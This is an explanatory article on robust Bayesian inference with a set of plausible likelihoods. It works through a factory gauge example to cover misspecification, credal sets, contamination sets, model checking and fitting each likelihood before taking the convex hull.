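# Robust Bayesian inference with a set of plausible likelihoods

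## What goes wrong when a Bayesian analysis rests on one wrong likelihood

In Bayesian inference, the analyst learns about an unknown quantity by stating how probable each of its values seemed before the data arrived and how probable the data would be under each value, then combining the two by Bayes' rule. The probability of the data under each value is called the likelihood. It rests on an assumption about how the data are produced, and in practice that assumption is almost always an approximation.

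Robust Bayesian inference studies how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs (Berger, 1994, *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*). When the likelihood is uncertain, the analyst can write down several plausible likelihoods, carry out the analysis with each, and keep the whole set of answers. The set is less precise than a single answer, but the loss is justified because a single wrong likelihood usually gives a precise answer, without the vagueness that would warn the analyst. More data usually makes that answer more precise without correcting it.

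### A gauge with three plausible laws

A factory holds a batch of parts that is either good (G) or bad (B). Before any test, an inspector gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. These are the prior probabilities. The inspector cannot see the state of the batch but has a gauge that reads high or low, and it reads high more often when the batch is good. How much more often is in doubt, and three laws are plausible:

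| | Chance of a high reading if the batch is good | Chance of a high reading if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Law 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Law 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The gauge is accurate under law 1 but little better than a coin toss under law 3. The inspector takes four readings, which are independent given the batch's state, and gets three high and one low.

Suppose first that the inspector trusts only law 2. A good batch produces this run of readings with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1029, and a bad batch with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0384. These are the likelihoods of G and B. The order of the readings doesn't matter, since the factors are the same in any order.

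Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.05145 for G and 0.0192 for B. Their sum, 0.07065, is the marginal likelihood: the probability that the model gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior. The posterior probability of G is its share of that sum, 0.05145 / 0.07065 = 0.728. In general form, with θ for the unknown quantity and y for the data, Bayes' rule is

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × p(y | θ) / marginal likelihood of y.

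The same calculation is quicker in odds. Under law 2, each high reading multiplies the odds on a good batch by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each low reading multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Starting from even odds, three highs and a low give odds of 2.68 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.728.

The inspector may also want to predict the gauge's next reading. The predictive distribution averages over what is still unknown about the batch, which gives a high reading probability 0.728 × 0.7 + 0.272 × 0.4 = 0.618. Before the data, this probability was 0.55. Both 0.728 and 0.618 reflect the inspector's uncertainty about the batch but not about the gauge, because choosing law 2 removed that uncertainty from the analysis.

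### Misspecification and the closest parameter

A model is misspecified if no value of its parameter gives the true law of the data, and correctly specified otherwise. Jewson (2026) uses this definition in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, without taking a side on whether the data or the model is at fault. An outlier, for instance, can be a bad measurement or a sign of something the model left out. In the gauge example, the parameter has only two values, so law 2 allows only two long-run frequencies of high readings, 0.7 and 0.4. Law 2 is misspecified for a gauge with any other frequency.

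Suppose the gauge has drifted and now reads high 60% of the time on a bad batch. The inspector, still using law 2, takes 100 readings from one such batch and gets 60 highs and 40 lows. The odds on a good batch are now 1.75⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 348 to 1. The inspector's posterior probability that the batch is good is 0.997, and the predictive probability of a high reading is 0.70, although the true probability is 0.60.

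This happens because a posterior concentrates on whichever parameter value comes closest to the truth, however far away that is. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true law g and a model law p, it is the average, over data drawn from g, of the logarithm of g(x)/p(x):

KL(g, p) = Σ g(x) log [g(x) / p(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is zero when the two laws agree and positive otherwise. For a true frequency of 0.6, the divergence to the G law (0.7) is 0.023 and the divergence to the B law (0.4) is 0.081, so G is the closer of the two.

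The posterior odds between two parameter values are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With n independent observations, the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of n terms. By the law of large numbers, the sum grows like n times the average term, which is the difference between the two values' divergences. Here the difference is 0.0585 per reading in favour of G, so 100 readings give a factor of e to the power 5.85, which is the 348 above. The posterior odds of the closest value against any other therefore grow exponentially with n. Econometricians call the closest value the pseudo-true value, and Li, Wu and colleagues use the same term in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*.

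Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version, with a rate of convergence, for models that may have infinitely many parameters. Their result requires that the smallest divergence is finite, that the prior puts enough probability near the closest point, and that the model is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples in which it is not enough for the prior to satisfy the usual condition of giving weight to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the closest law.

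Two parameter values can also fit equally well on average. Suppose an inspector trusts law 1, but the gauge follows law 3 and the batch is bad. Highs and lows are then equally frequent. Under law 1 each high multiplies the odds on a good batch by 4 and each low divides them by 4, so the odds equal 4 to the power of the lead of highs over lows. That lead is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the number of readings. After 100 readings the inspector has a 38% chance of giving odds of at least 256 to 1 on a good batch, and the same chance of giving such odds on a bad one. The inspector will probably end up close to certain, even though the readings contain almost no evidence about the batch under law 1.

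A poor prior is a milder problem than a wrong likelihood. In the example of the drifted gauge with 60 highs, an inspector who starts with a probability of 0.3 for a good batch finishes at 0.993, and one who starts at 0.7 finishes at 0.999. The data nearly remove their disagreement, but the error they share remains. Jewson notes more generally that the prior's influence fades as the sample grows in models with finitely many parameters, whereas more data generally cannot fix a wrong likelihood.

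A wrong likelihood can still lead to the right answer. If the gauge follows law 3 and the inspector uses law 2, the posterior ends up on the correct state of the batch, because 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than to 0.4, and 0.5 is closer to 0.4 than to 0.7. The definition of misspecification also misses one kind of error. If a bad batch read high exactly 70% of the time, law 2 would count as correctly specified because it contains the true frequency, even though it assigns that frequency to the wrong state.

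### When the stated spread is wrong

Even when the closest parameter is the one the analyst wanted, the posterior can have the wrong width. Suppose an analyst measures a quantity θ n times, assumes normal noise with variance 1, and starts from a flat prior. The posterior is then normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/n. Now suppose the true noise follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric about zero, has variance 3, and produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does.

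The closest parameter value is the true θ, so the posterior concentrates in the right place. But the variance of the sample mean is 3/n, three times what the analyst's model implies. With 100 measurements, the analyst reports a 95% interval of ±0.196 around the mean, but the correct interval is ±0.339. Across repeated data sets, the reported interval contains the true θ about 74% of the time. With 10,000 measurements, the interval shrinks to ±0.0196 and its coverage is still about 74%.

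In general, the posterior variance is approximately 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at the closest parameter value. The variance of the estimate across data sets is J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J is between two factors of 1/V. The two variances agree when the model is right, because J then equals V, but they generally differ when it is wrong. In the example, V is 1 and J is 3.

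*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that the posterior takes this form in large samples. It illustrates the result with the same normal model, but with a general true variance in place of 3. The intervals are too narrow when that variance exceeds 1 and too wide when it is below 1, and the fraction that contain the target can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. In a worked case from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), the noise is logistic and four times as spread out as the model assumes. The nominal 95% interval then contains the target about 56% of the time in theory and 55% in simulation.

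Estimating the variance instead of fixing it at 1 repairs the interval for θ, because the fitted variance tends to 3. Similarly, Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2006 that a Bayesian regression with normal errors can recover the regression function even when the errors are not normal. Estimating the variance is sometimes enough for analysts who only need to estimate a mean, and other corrections go further while still using a single distribution.

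No amount of data corrects the predictive distribution, because no normal distribution has heavy tails. The best-fitting normal, with variance 3, gives a new measurement about one chance in 16,000 of landing more than four standard deviations from the centre, but the true chance is about one in 160. Someone who uses the normal fit to set a safety margin at that distance will underestimate the chance of exceeding it by a factor of a hundred.

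The likelihood's tails also affect the estimate. The logarithm of a density goes to minus infinity as the density goes to zero, so under a thin-tailed likelihood a single distant point has a large effect. Adding one measurement of 10 to 99 measurements that average zero moves the normal model's estimate by 0.1, which is one posterior standard deviation. Under a Student t likelihood with 3 degrees of freedom, the estimate would move by about 0.006.

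The theory no longer applies when the tail is heavier still. Under Cauchy noise (a Student t with 1 degree of freedom), every normal distribution is infinitely far from the truth, so there is no closest parameter to converge to. The mean of 10,000 Cauchy measurements is exactly as scattered as a single measurement, but an analyst who assumes normal noise with variance 1 would still report an interval of ±0.02.

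### Credal sets, hulls and vertices

An analyst who does not know which of several likelihoods is right can use a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, in place of a single distribution. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, with weights that are at least zero and sum to one, and a closed set includes its boundary. The convex hull of a finite list of distributions is the set of all their weighted averages, and its vertices are the distributions on the list that are not weighted averages of the others.

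Distributions over three outcomes can be drawn as points in an equilateral triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one outcome. The probability of an outcome is the point's distance from the side opposite that outcome's corner, divided by the triangle's height. Suppose that a gauge of another make reads high, middle or low, and that three fitted models give these respective probabilities for the next reading: P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), Q = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and R = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Their convex hull is a smaller triangle with corners P, Q and R. A fourth model, S = (0.40, 0.36, 0.24), equals 0.4P + 0.4Q + 0.2R, so it lies inside the smaller triangle and does not change the hull.

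The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For a high reading these are 0.2 (from R) and 0.6 (from P). For "high or middle" they are 0.4 and 0.9. For the opposite event, a low reading, they are 0.1 and 0.6. The lower probability of an event is always one minus the upper probability of its opposite, so the lower probability of "high or middle" is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

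The extremes came from P, Q and R because any member of the hull is an average w₁P + w₂Q + w₃R, and its probability for an event A is the same average of the three probabilities, w₁P(A) + w₂Q(A) + w₃R(A). An average cannot be smaller than its smallest input or larger than its largest. Putting all the weight on the model with the smallest P(A), Q(A) or R(A) therefore attains the minimum, and putting it all on the model with the largest attains the maximum. In the picture, the points that give A a fixed probability form a straight line across the triangle. As this line slides in one direction, it last touches the small triangle at a corner, or along a whole edge with a corner at each end.

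The set contains infinitely many distributions, but checking its vertices is enough to find the bounds on a probability. The same is true for the expected value of any quantity, because expectations average in the same way. The vertices are also enough for conditioning. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 1997) uses the known result that applying Bayes' rule to the vertices alone and taking the convex hull gives the full set of posteriors. Checking the vertices is not enough for variance, because the largest variance in a hull can lie in its interior. For example, a distribution that puts all its probability on 0 and one that puts it all on 1 both have variance zero, but their even mixture has variance 0.25.

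Whether a member of the set is a vertex depends on what the analyst is averaging. For a batch known to be good, the three gauge laws give chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 that the next reading is high. Law 2 is midway between the other two, so it is not a vertex. For a bad batch the chances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and law 2 is again an average of the others, with weight one third on law 1 and two thirds on law 3. But a gauge law is a pair of chances, one for each state of the batch, and no single choice of weights gives both 0.7 and 0.4. Law 2 is therefore a vertex when the laws are treated as pairs, and an analyst who removed it because of the good-batch chances would change the set.

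### Doubt about the prior and doubt about the likelihood

Statisticians and philosophers arrived at sets of distributions separately, because they doubted different inputs. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, doubted the likelihood. He noted that Gauss had assumed normal errors mainly for mathematical convenience, and that the central limit theorem can at most explain why many distributions are approximately normal. Huber therefore let the true distribution range over a set around the normal one, in which gross errors affect a small fraction of the observations, and looked for the estimator whose worst large-sample variance over the set was smallest. For a general convex set, the best estimator in the class he studied is the maximum likelihood estimator for the member with the least Fisher information, meaning the one under which data are least informative about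 the unknown. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called this the founding paper of the theory of robustness. Huber's work was not Bayesian, and he used the set to choose a single procedure rather than keeping it in the final answer.

From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person's state of probability judgment can be a convex set of permissible distributions. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguished such indeterminate probabilities from the weaker idea of imprecise ones. Someone with imprecise probabilities is committed to one exact distribution but cannot identify it, while someone with indeterminate probabilities declines to single one out. The inspector with three gauge laws could be in either position, and the convex hull calculations are the same in both.

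Levi included the averages because he saw the set as a record of conflict, and a weighted average of two opposed distributions has, in his words, "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". According to the *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities, Levi does not clearly spell out why he allows these averages and only these. The appendix also raises the difficulty that an average need not preserve independence, even when both distributions agree on it. In the gauge example, laws 1 and 3 both make successive readings on a good batch independent, with chances of 0.8 and 0.6 for a high reading. An even average of the two laws gives a 0.7 chance of a high reading and a (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.50 chance of two in a row, whereas independence would require 0.49.

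Bayesian statisticians usually worked with a set of priors. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) applied the form of Huber's set to the prior, giving most of the weight to a baseline prior and the rest to other priors. They then calculated the resulting range of posterior probabilities. For the gauge, if law 2 is held fixed and the prior probability of a good batch ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the four readings give a posterior probability between 0.53 and 0.86. Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined much of the earlier work on lower and upper probability into one theory of statistics and did much to establish the name "imprecise probability".

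This division of labour has lasted. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, review only sets of priors and say that misspecification of the likelihood is typically left to frequentist robust statistics. Jewson explains that the prior drew the most criticism and defence because it is the one ingredient peculiar to Bayesian analysis. Yet errors in the prior tend to matter less as data accumulate. Bayesian analyses with sets of likelihoods have stayed rare, though Box and Tiao considered a family with adjustable tails in 1962 and Lavine carried out the most extensive formal study in 1991.

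Posteriors from different likelihoods can be hard to compare because the likelihoods often do not share a parameter. For example, the scale parameters of a normal distribution and a Student t measure different spreads, so a range running from one posterior to the other would mean little. The gauge avoids this problem because "good" means the same under all three laws. Even when models do not share a parameter, each gives a probability to the next observation, and those probabilities can be compared directly.

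## Choosing the likelihoods that go into the set

The inspector was given three gauge laws. In practice an analyst has to decide which likelihoods are plausible, and every later bound depends on that decision. The analyst can list rival laws, include every law that differs from a baseline by at most a set amount, or specify a separate law for each source of data. These approaches suit different kinds of doubt, and an analyst can combine them.

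### A list of rival laws

Listing the likelihoods works when the analyst can name the alternatives. For measurement errors, the usual candidates are the normal distribution, the Student t, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. For a yes-or-no outcome, the candidates may differ in their link function, the curve that turns a measured quantity into a probability. For a neural network, they may differ in architecture, as Caprio, Dutta and colleagues propose in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023).

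The table compares three error laws with the same centre and the same variance.

| | Chance of an error within one standard deviation | Chance of an error beyond four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.68 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Laplace | 0.76 | 1 in 290 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.82 | 1 in 160 |

The choice of likelihood makes a modest difference for typical errors and a large one for a safety margin far from the centre of the distribution. The likelihoods in the set should therefore differ in the part of the distribution that the decision depends on.

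A list of likelihoods is easy to explain and criticise because each member is an ordinary, named model. But the list includes only models the analyst thought of, and taking its convex hull adds only mixtures of those models.

### A contamination set around one law

Some analysts trust one law for most of the data but can't say what the rest looks like. A contamination set covers that case. It holds every distribution of the form

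P = (1 − η)P₀ + ηQ,

where P₀ is the baseline law, η is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and Q is any distribution at all. Huber's gross errors have this form. Because Q can give an event A any probability from 0 to 1, the lower and upper probabilities of A are

(1 − η)P₀(A) and (1 − η)P₀(A) + η,

unless A is impossible or certain. Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, use these bounds for both the prior and the likelihood of a regression model.

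With law 2 for the gauge and η = 0.1, the chance of a high reading is between 0.63 and 0.73 for a good batch and between 0.36 and 0.46 for a bad one. If the same pair of chances produced all four of the inspector's readings, the posterior probability of a good batch is between 0.64 and 0.78, compared with 0.728 under law 2 alone.

The interval for every event has width η, however rare the event is under the baseline. With a normal baseline and η at 0.01, the upper bound on the probability of an error beyond four standard deviations is just over 0.01, which is above the Student t's probability of 1 in 160. But the upper bound for an error beyond forty standard deviations is also 0.01. The set protects against any tail, so it gives no information about how heavy the tail is.

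Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues advise analysts who know the field to set η to the largest fraction of corrupted, outlying or shifted observations that seems likely. Otherwise, they recommend reporting the results for a range of η values. Analysts can also choose η by checking how often the resulting prediction regions contain the outcome in labelled data held back from the fit. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine η without an assumption about how the contamination arises.

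The paper also uses η in two senses. In its formal definition, the mixture applies to the joint law of all n training outputs, so η is the weight on the possibility that the data set as a whole follows some other law. Its advice and its simulation, in which each label is an outlier with probability η, concern single observations. These probabilities can be very different. If each of 100 observations independently has a 5% chance of corruption, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

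An unrestricted Q causes trouble when the data are continuous, because Q can put all its probability in a narrow spike around the observed value. With η at 0.05, a spike of width 0.001 adds 50 to the density there, whereas a normal density with variance 1 never exceeds 0.4. Each parameter value can have its own contaminant, so the analyst can make any value look overwhelmingly better than any other by giving it the spike, and the data then cannot rule out any value. Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues note that there is generally no finite upper density unless the contaminating densities have a ceiling M, in which case (1 − η)p₀ + ηM is an upper bound, where p₀ is the baseline density. With M at 0.4 and η at 0.05, contamination adds at most 0.02 to the density anywhere. The gauge doesn't have this problem, because the probability of a high reading cannot exceed 1.

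### One law for each data source

The likelihood is often uncertain because the data come from several sources that differ, such as hospitals with different patients. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) assume that each training set came from a different distribution. The analyst specifies one likelihood per training set, contaminates each by its own amount if desired, and takes the convex hull of the resulting likelihoods. The aim is to make predictions for a new source that may match none of the old ones.

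Their worked example has four sources and three possible outcomes. The last two rows give the range of each outcome's probability.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 (contamination 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Source 2 (contamination 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Source 3 (contamination 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Source 4 (contamination 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
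| Hull without contamination | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Hull with contamination | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.08 to 0.82 | 0.09 to 0.68 |

Source 4's law is a weighted average of the laws of source 2 (weight 1/6) and source 3 (weight 5/6), so it is not a vertex. It sets none of the bounds, even after contamination. Source 2, which has the most contamination, sets the upper bound for outcome 1.

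An analyst should keep the hull as well as the table of ranges. The distribution (0.09, 0.23, 0.68) satisfies every bound in the last row, but it is outside the hull. In the hull, outcome 3 has probability 0.68 only if outcome 1 has probability 0.24. The set of all distributions within the bounds is therefore larger than the hull, although Caprio, Sultana and colleagues treat the two as the same.

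The same paper also builds a set from raw frequencies, taking a value's smallest positive frequency across the data sets as its lower probability. In the paper's example, the value 4 makes up three of the nine observations in one data set and none of the eight in another, so 4 gets a lower probability of 1/3. The paper ignores the zeros because data sets that don't overlap would otherwise give a lower probability of 0 to values the analyst has seen. The drawback is that the set excludes the second data set's own frequencies.

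The theory's guarantees require the new source's law to be in the set, which Caprio, Sultana and colleagues list as a limitation. They call the assumption natural when the sources involve similar tasks, but a hull of fitted laws can exclude a source that seems to lie between them. Their experiments, which use only synthetic data, include normal laws with variance 1 centred at −5, 0 and 5. A new normal source with variance 1 and centre 2.5 would give a value between 1.5 and 3.5 a probability of 0.68. The upper probability over the hull is 0.07, because mixtures of the laws centred at 0 and 5 have low density near 2.5, where the new law peaks. An analyst who expects intermediate sources has to add intermediate laws to the list.

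### Discarding members that conflict with the data

Bickel (2014), in *Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict*, criticizes robust Bayesian analysis because nothing can count against a set that the analyst fixes in advance, and because the field gives little guidance on how to specify that set. An analyst who uses ordinary model checking may find that a model conflicts with the data and still have no rule for what to do next.

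Bickel proposes starting with a broad class of models, checking each one against the data, discarding those that fail, and hedging over the rest. If every model fails, the analyst learns that the whole class was inadequate. Ranking the models by relative fit cannot reveal this, since one of them always comes out best. Bickel also argues that passing a check does not justify relying on one model alone, because many models usually pass the same check.

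In the main version, each model M has an alternative, written ¬M, and the measure of conflict is

w(M) = log₂ [probability of the data under M / probability of the data under ¬M].

The analyst keeps each model M whose w(M) is above a threshold. A value of −1 counts as weak evidence against M, −3 as strong and −7 as overwhelming. At −3, the data are eight times as probable under the alternative as under M.

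Which models stay in the set depends heavily on the alternative. In Bickel's first example, each model is a normal distribution with a fixed mean and variance 1, and the alternative spreads the mean over a normal distribution with variance one million. An alternative this vague gives any particular observation little probability, so at a threshold of −3 the analyst keeps every mean within about 4.2 standard deviations of the observation. A conventional 5% significance test would keep only those within 1.96.

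Bickel also applies the check to a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, at eight sites. Each site has a 50% prior probability of a real effect, and the models differ in how strong that effect would be. Without the check, the set could include models with effects so strong that no site's modest result would be compatible with them, and the probability of no effect could approach 1 at every site. After Bickel discards the models with strong evidence against them, the probability of no effect is between 25% and 50% at the first site and between 50% and 90% at the second.

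The alternative in this version has the same family of sampling distributions as M and differs only in its prior, so the formula doesn't test a likelihood directly. Bickel says the approach works with any method of eliminating models, including p-values. Choosing a set of likelihoods requires that extension.

The drifted gauge gave 60 highs in 100 readings. Law 1 predicts about 80 highs or about 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so the inspector discards it. Under law 2, a good batch produces a count at least 10 away from the expected 70 about 4% of the time, so the inspector discards law 2 at a 5% threshold but keeps it at a 1% threshold. Law 3 predicts 60 for a good batch, which matches the count, so the inspector keeps it. Bickel (2015), in *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict*, concedes that such a sharp threshold is an idealisation, since it treats a barely adequate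 model like the best one and a barely inadequate model like the worst.

### Measuring sensitivity to the likelihood

Sets of likelihoods are still rarely used. Di Noia, Ruggeri and Mira (2024), in *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness*, attribute this to the difficulty of the mathematics and computation, and to a common view that the likelihood is more objective than the prior. Vernon and Gosling (2017), in *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses*, also found that changes to the likelihood had proved harder to analyse, and that in high dimensions it is difficult even to define a sensible class of priors or likelihoods without getting vacuous results. Part of the difficulty is that Bayes' rule uses the distribution of a single observation once for each of the n observations, so a small change to that distribution is repeated n times.

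Di Noia and colleagues measure the effect of a small change without building a set. Let F(x | θ) be the model's probability of an observation no larger than x. They replace F with F raised to a power α. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 2 the new law is that of the larger of two independent draws, so a power slightly above 1 moves a little probability towards large values. The sensitivity is the rate at which a posterior average, such as the mean of θ, changes as α moves away from 1. They prove that it equals

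Cov[θ, Σ log F(xᵢ | θ)],

where the covariance is over the original posterior. An analyst who already has samples from the posterior computes the sum for each sampled θ and takes the covariance of the two columns. There is no need to fit the model again.

One of their examples shows why the likelihood deserves this attention. The data are exponential waiting times with rate θ, and the distortion moves probability towards small values. As the sample grows, the sensitivity tends to −θ, and in a simulation with a true rate of 0.5 it settled near −0.5. So a distortion of α = 1.1 lowers the estimated rate by about 9%, even in a very large sample. By comparison, the posterior standard deviation with 1,000 observations is only about 3% of the rate.

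The measure is less useful for choosing between likelihoods. Di Noia and colleagues fitted three distributions to the failure times of 84 aircraft windshields. The exponential had a sensitivity of 0.25, against −3.80 for the gamma distribution's shape parameter, but the exponential also fitted badly, and they warn that a poor fit can undermine the diagnostic. The sensitivities are also in the units of each model's own parameters, so comparisons between families are doubtful. The measure works better for checking whether a conclusion from one likelihood would shift if the tails were slightly different.

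Vernon and Gosling point out that local measures of this kind depend on the starting model and can fail when the posterior's response to changes is strongly nonlinear. They instead treat the whole Bayesian analysis as a slow computer program whose inputs are the modelling choices. The analyst runs it for a limited number of choices and fits a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator, which estimates the results for the choices in between and gives an uncertainty for each estimate.

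### The distance argument

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* gives a general argument for using a set of likelihoods. If the distance from a set to the true law is defined as the distance from its nearest member, then the set is at least as close to the true law as any single likelihood in it, whatever measure of distance is used. The distance is zero if the set contains the true law.

The argument is correct, but it proves very little. The distance from the set to the truth is defined as the smallest distance from any member, so it can't be larger than the distance from a particular member. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the result essentially only applies that definition. By the same reasoning, the set of all distributions is at distance zero from every truth, yet it only bounds the probability of each uncertain event between 0 and 1. The analyst also doesn't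 know which member is nearest to the truth, and a cautious rule is based on the worst member.

Suppose the inspector can pay 0.65 for a bet that returns 1 if the next reading from a good batch is high. The chance of a high reading is between 0.6 and 0.8 under the three laws, so an inspector who takes only bets that are favourable under every law declines. If law 2 is true, the chance is 0.7, and declining gives up an average gain of 0.05, even though the set contains the true law. An inspector who trusts law 2 alone accepts the bet and makes that gain, but loses 0.05 on average if law 3 is true. Whether the set improves decisions depends on which law is true, on the stakes and on the decision rule, and the distance argument leaves out all three.

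### Faults in the make-up of a set

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues suggest that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough, but they give no experiment to support this. Their image-classification tests use four priors with a single likelihood, so they don't show how many likelihoods are needed. Adding a prior or likelihood to the set can widen the bounds but never narrow them. Each pair of prior and likelihood needs its own fit, so five of each means 25 fits.

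Near-duplicates take up places in the set and usually add little. The logistic and probit links, the two most common, never differ by more than about 0.01 in probability once the analyst rescales one to match the other, so including both adds almost nothing for outcomes of middling probability. Far out in the tail, though, the logistic gives a chance of about 1 in 900 where the probit gives 1 in 30,000. A near-duplicate barely affects the hull, but agreement among several close copies can look like evidence of robustness. Near-duplicates also distort any step that weights the members, because a likelihood that appears twice counts twice.

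Members of the set can also look different but share a false assumption. Suppose 100 measurements come from 10 sessions of 10, and errors within a session have correlation 0.3. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times its value under independence. An analyst who assumes independent normal errors, and knows their variance, reports a 95% interval that contains the true value about 69% of the time. Adding the Laplace and Student t laws changes the shape of the errors but keeps the independence, so the hull has the same fault. The set needs a member that allows sessions to differ. A check against the data may also miss the problem because, as Bickel notes, each check detects only certain kinds of departure. A histogram of the errors would show nothing wrong, but a comparison of the session averages probably would.

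The drifted gauge's true behaviour is outside the hull, because the gauge reads high 60% of the time on a bad batch and none of the three laws puts that chance above 0.5. After 60 highs in 100 readings, all three laws favour a good batch. The smallest probability they give it is 0.88, under law 3, so that is the lower probability of the wrong answer. Law 3 also passes the check against the data. More readings strengthen the wrong conclusion, and after 600 highs in 1,000, law 3 gives odds of more than 500 million to 1 on a good batch.

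The inspector could bring the true law into the set by contaminating law 3 with an η of at least 0.2. Even at η = 0.2, the chance of a high reading could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68 for a good batch and from 0.40 to 0.60 for a bad one. A long run with 60% highs is compatible with both, so the inspector could no longer tell a good batch from a bad one, however many readings there were.

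## Fitting each likelihood and taking the convex hull

Once the analyst has a list of likelihoods, they fit each one by ordinary Bayesian inference. The procedure below assumes that a single unknown likelihood from the list produced all the data.

### One fit for each prior and likelihood

Suppose there are K plausible priors and S plausible likelihoods. The analyst takes every pair and does two calculations.

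1. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, qₖₛ(θ) = πₖ(θ) pₛ(y | θ) / mₖₛ, where πₖ is the prior, pₛ is the likelihood and mₖₛ is the marginal likelihood of the data under that pair.
2. Averaging pₛ over this posterior gives the predictive distribution of the next observation, fₖₛ(y′) = ∫ pₛ(y′ | θ) qₖₛ(θ) dθ, with a sum in place of the integral when θ has finitely many values.

The convex hull of the K × S predictive distributions is the predictive credal set. For the gauge there is one prior (1/2 for each state of the batch) and three laws, so the inspector does three fits. After three high readings and one low one, the results are:

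| | Posterior probability of a good batch | Chance that the next reading is high | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.0544 |
| Law 2 | 0.728 | 0.618 | 0.0707 |
| Law 3 | 0.580 | 0.558 | 0.0745 |

The next reading has only two possible outcomes, so the hull is an interval, with the chance of a high reading between 0.558 and 0.765. Before the data, the same three laws gave an interval from 0.50 to 0.55. The readings raised all three predictions but also made the interval about four times as wide, because the laws differ in how much a high reading reveals about the batch.

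The second calculation has to use the same likelihood as the first. If the inspector combined law 3's posterior with law 1's chances, the prediction would be 0.580 × 0.8 + 0.420 × 0.2 = 0.548, which is below the prediction of every law on the list.

An inspector who also doubts the prior repeats the fits for each candidate prior. With prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for a good batch, there are six fits, and the interval for a high reading widens to between 0.537 and 0.784. The number of fits grows quickly with the number of uncertain parts in a model. Cozman notes that exact bounds in a network of variables take one run for every combination of vertices, so ten uncertain parts with three vertices each would need 59,049 runs. Alternatively, the analyst can add a variable recording which vertex applies, then read off the extremes from a single larger calculation that covers every combination.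 This saves time but uses more memory.

### Why weighting the likelihoods gives nothing outside the hull

Some analysts would rather give each likelihood a probability and report one averaged answer. The separate fits already contain every answer of this kind. Take one prior π and give likelihood s the prior weight wₛ, with the weights summing to one. The averaged likelihood is Σ wₛ pₛ(y | θ), so the posterior is proportional to

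π(θ) Σ wₛ pₛ(y | θ) = Σ wₛ π(θ) pₛ(y | θ).

Bayes' rule for likelihood s alone gives π(θ) pₛ(y | θ) = mₛ qₛ(θ). Substituting this turns the right-hand side into Σ wₛ mₛ qₛ(θ). Each qₛ has total probability one, so the whole expression has total Σ wᵣ mᵣ, and dividing by that total gives

q(θ) = Σ vₛ qₛ(θ), with vₛ = wₛ mₛ / Σ wᵣ mᵣ.

The new weights vₛ are non-negative and sum to one, so the averaged posterior is in the hull of the separate posteriors. Updating on the data shifts weight towards the likelihoods that gave the data more probability.

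Every point of the hull is also the posterior for some choice of prior weights. Setting the prior weights wₛ proportional to vₛ / mₛ gives posterior weights vₛ, because the marginal likelihoods mₛ cancel. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, state this result and its converse for several likelihoods with a common prior. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, prove the corresponding result for several priors with one likelihood, using the same formula for the prior weights.

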